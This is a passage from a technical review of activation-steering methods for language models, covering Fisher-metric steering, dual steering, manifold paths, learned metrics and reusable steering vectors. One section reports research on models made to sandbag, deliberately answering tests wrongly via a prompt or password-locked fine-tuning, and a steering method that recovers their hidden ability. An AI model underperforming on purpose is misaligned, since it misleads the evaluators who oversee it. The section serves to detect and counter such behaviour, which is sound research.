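Wang and colleagues attribute this to G becoming less uneven. If κ is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, the flat metric can cost at most

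(1 + κ)² / (4κ)

times as much as the best step. In Llama, however, κ was about 4,000 at layer 16 and 3,900 at layer 24, which puts the limit near 1,000 at both layers. Such a high limit can't explain why ten of 18 comparisons were significant at layer 16 and only one at layer 24.

The other explanation, based on where q lies relative to the sensitive directions, has more support. At the deepest layers tested in Llama and Qwen, FishBack's gain was larger when the output was more sensitive to the change that a step along q causes in the final stream. The rank correlations were 0.50 in Llama and 0.62 in Qwen. At the early layers, they were roughly zero in Llama and −0.16 in Qwen. GPT-2 Small doesn't fit this pattern. Its correlation at the deepest layer was −0.41, based on only 28 cases, and FishBack did significantly better in all 18 comparisons at that layer.

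### Steering in the output layer's own coordinates

FishBack extends earlier work on the final layer, where no later blocks complicate the geometry. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, describe each output distribution by a second set of coordinates, the average unembedding row under that distribution:

φ(λ) = Σ_i p_i w_i

Ordinary steering adds a multiple of the probe β to λ. Their method, dual steering, looks for the λ whose φ has moved along β instead:

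φ(λ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ

This follows from the same kind of optimization. The KL divergence from the original distribution to the new one has the gradient φ(λ) − φ(λ₀) with respect to λ. Where the divergence is smallest for a fixed concept score βᵀλ, this gradient is parallel to β. Unlike the quadratic estimate, this result is exact for changes of any size, as long as a minimum exists. For a small step δ, φ changes by Hδ, where H is the covariance of the unembedding rows. The step is then proportional to H⁻¹β, which is the FishBack formula with no layers between the intervention and the output.

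Park and colleagues illustrate the difference with Gemma-3-4B and a sentence about what it costs taxpayers to build and maintain something. Adding β to steer towards the third-person verb form moved a lot of probability to the unrelated token "to" along the way. Dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Park and colleagues' guarantee for off-target tokens depends on the same equal-odds assumption as Wang and colleagues' theorem.

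Dual steering is correct for the final layer, but applying H unchanged at an earlier layer ignores the layers in between. Suppose those layers move the signal in h₁ to the second coordinate of λ, and the output is very sensitive to that coordinate. G then gives a large weight to changes in h₁, whereas H gives that weight to changes in h₂.

Wang and colleagues tested this substitution. At matched concept change, using H caused 1.35 to 2.72 times as much off-target KL as using G in GPT-2 Small, depending on the layer, and 1.41 to 3.56 times as much in Qwen. The Qwen figures come from only 12 to 22 cases per layer, because steering with H reached at most 20% of targets. Llama had too few usable cases to support a conclusion. In the larger models, H barely changed the direction of q (median cosine 0.90 to 0.95), so most of the correction was lost. In GPT-2 Small, H changed the direction more,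 but using the flat metric caused less off-target change at three of the four layers.

Wang and colleagues report that the disadvantage of H tended to grow towards the output, even though H and G become identical once only the unembedding is left. They do not explain why.

### Choosing a path instead of a direction

A straight line between two activations can pass through poor intermediate states even when both endpoints are good. At the final layer, the distribution halfway between two values of λ is proportional to √(p_i p′_i), which gives more weight to tokens that are plausible at both ends. Suppose one context gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, "Berlin" 0.001 and "the" 0.099, and the other swaps the two cities. At the midpoint, "the" has a probability of 0.62 and each city only 0.19. Park and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model, where tokens such as "the" and "called"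 replaced the city names in the middle. The midpoint in φ is instead the average of the two distributions, which gives each city in the example a probability of 0.45.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, looked for better steering paths at an intermediate layer. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages in order. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, they replaced the activation with each of 50 points along this curve.

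Steering along the curve moved the probability through Wednesday and Thursday, while steering along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours. The same happened with months, letters and ages. To quantify this, a second curve was fitted through the average output distributions of normal runs. The distance of each steered output distribution p from this curve was calculated as −log Σ√(p_i q_i), where q is the nearest distribution on the curve, and then averaged over the steered outputs.

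They also worked backward from a path along the output curve, searching for activations that would produce those outputs. They then compared the result with the curve through the activations. The R² columns show how closely the two matched.

| Task | Distance: activation curve | Distance: straight line | R²: path from outputs | R²: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
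| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, the distances are 2.8 times as large for the straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude from both experiments that the activations and the outputs have nearly the same geometry. They measure small output changes with the squared Hellinger distance, ½ Σ(√p_i − √p′_i)², which is about a quarter of the KL divergence. Pulling this distance back through the Jacobian gives G, apart from this factor and the merging of all tokens other than the possible answers.

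The agreement is weaker than it seems, partly because the R² for ages is 0.47. G has so few sensitive directions that many different activations produce almost the same output, so the outputs alone can't determine a unique path. The search excluded most of the alternatives because it covered only the 32 leading principal components of the activations. The R² also counted differences only in directions along which the activation curve extends, so a path could have left the curve in another direction without lowering the score.

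The steering result is more convincing, but it concerns intermediate points. The curve and the straight line start and end at the same activations, so someone who only wants to replace Tuesday with Friday gains nothing from the curve. The curve also uses the average activations for all the days in between, while the straight line uses only those at the two endpoints. This extra information clearly helps with gradual changes. For example, on a grid of words that the model had learned from its prompt, following a fitted surface changed the horizontal position while keeping the vertical one fixed.

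### Learning the metric from examples

The curve requires labelled activations and a known order for the answers. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, instead train an encoder ψ, a small network that maps activations to points in another space. They train it so that the distance between two points matches the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs for the corresponding prompts. With J_ψ as the encoder's Jacobian, the learned metric is

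J_ψᵀJ_ψ + εI

where the small constant ε keeps every direction from having zero length. The researcher has to list the possible answer tokens but doesn't need to label each prompt. Computing this Jacobian also takes far less compute than differentiating through the rest of the language model.

On the same four tasks, the learned paths reached the target answer with 1.4 to 5.7 times the probability of the better baseline, either the straight line or the fitted curve. Compared with the baselines' outputs, their intermediate outputs were 12 times closer to normal for weekdays and 2.4 times closer for months, but further from normal for letters and ages, which have more possible answers. The method worked only when the encoder received all 4,096 entries of the activation, and variants limited to 64 principal components didn't reproduce the effect.

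A metric like this doesn't by itself keep a path close to normal activations. Compressing a direction makes movement along it shorter under the learned metric, so it reduces the penalty for that movement. Oozeer and colleagues describe the opposite effect, saying that movement away from normal activations is penalized because the encoder compresses those directions. G has the same weakness, which is another reason to limit step size in directions where movement has almost no length under G. Training on output distances may still produce good paths, but the encoder was trained only on normal activations, so its slopes elsewhere may not resemble the model's.

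### Vectors that have to work on new prompts

FishBack computes a separate step for each prompt, so it can use directions that happen to cause little unwanted change on that prompt. The same directions may cause more on other prompts, which makes them unreliable for a reusable vector. Shafran and Geva found that the best direction in one context usually aligned poorly in another.

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) faced this trade-off in *Activation Flow*, which studies models that deliberately give wrong answers on tests, known as sandbagging. A difference in means would require activations from honest answers, which an evaluator may not have. Their method needs only the correct answers to k multiple-choice questions. It adds the same vector x to the activations for every question and adjusts x until each correct answer's logit is 5 above that of the highest-scoring wrong answer.

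Let Δz contain the required changes in all the answer logits, and let J(x) contain their derivatives with respect to x at the current point. As t goes from 0 to 1, x follows

dx/dt = J(x)⁺ Δz

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse. This is the shortest movement that changes the logits at the required rate. Recomputing J along the path corrects for its curvature, and in the exact equation x arrives at the target logits. The rule uses a flat metric on activations and doesn't penalize changes to any other tokens.

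J⁺ causes a problem because it divides by the singular values of J, which are the gains of its different directions. To change the logits by 1, x has to move by 0.1 along a direction with a gain of 10, but by 10 along one with a gain of 0.1, often to fit a peculiarity of one training question. Tan and colleagues therefore kept only the five directions with the highest gain. This version no longer reaches the targets exactly, but it scored higher on new questions in 16 of 18 combinations of model and k.

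They tested it on three models, each made to sandbag either by a prompt or by fine-tuning that hides its ability behind a password. With 40 labelled questions, average accuracy on new questions from ARC-Easy, a school science test, rose from 0.05 to 0.85. Fine-tuning reached 0.88 with about 3,000 times as many trained parameters, and the honest models scored 0.92. Random guessing among four answers would give 0.25, so the starting accuracy of 0.05 means the models could tell which answers to avoid.

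Accuracy on unseen questions is a stronger outcome than off-target KL because the method doesn't optimize it directly, but it provides little information about side effects on other tasks. It is also unclear how much recomputing J contributes. With a single labelled question, one step of the shortest-movement rule, which uses only the starting Jacobian, already raised one Qwen model's accuracy from 0.04 to 0.59. The vectors were nearly perpendicular to the honest difference in means, with a median absolute cosine of 0.05. On two of the fine-tuned models, the vectors restored accuracy where the difference in means failed.

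Shafran and Geva also restrict vectors to sensitive directions, using a method they call causal probes. For each concept and layer, they average G over many texts and several later token positions. They then train a linear probe to detect the concept. After every update, they project the probe's weights onto the leading eigenvectors of the average, keeping at most 128 of about 4,000 directions.

In the main results, with 128 directions, median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The steering tests generated up to 50 tokens after neutral openings, using the best of 14 strengths, chosen by cross-validation. A language model then rated the text for concept expression and fluency. The median steering score was higher than with ordinary probes by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, with the largest gains in early and middle layers.

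Restricting the probe to the sensitive space must help in one of two ways. Either it removes a part of the probe that does some harm at high strengths, for instance by enlarging the stream so that normalization shrinks everything else, or it leads training to a better direction within the sensitive space. The gain can't be explained by ordinary probes having most of their length in directions with no effect, because a larger strength would make up for that, and the experiment tried strengths up to 100.

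The percentages also look large partly because ordinary probes steer badly, as they did in AxBench. Causal probes often performed about as well as difference-in-means vectors, which require neither Jacobians nor a trained classifier.
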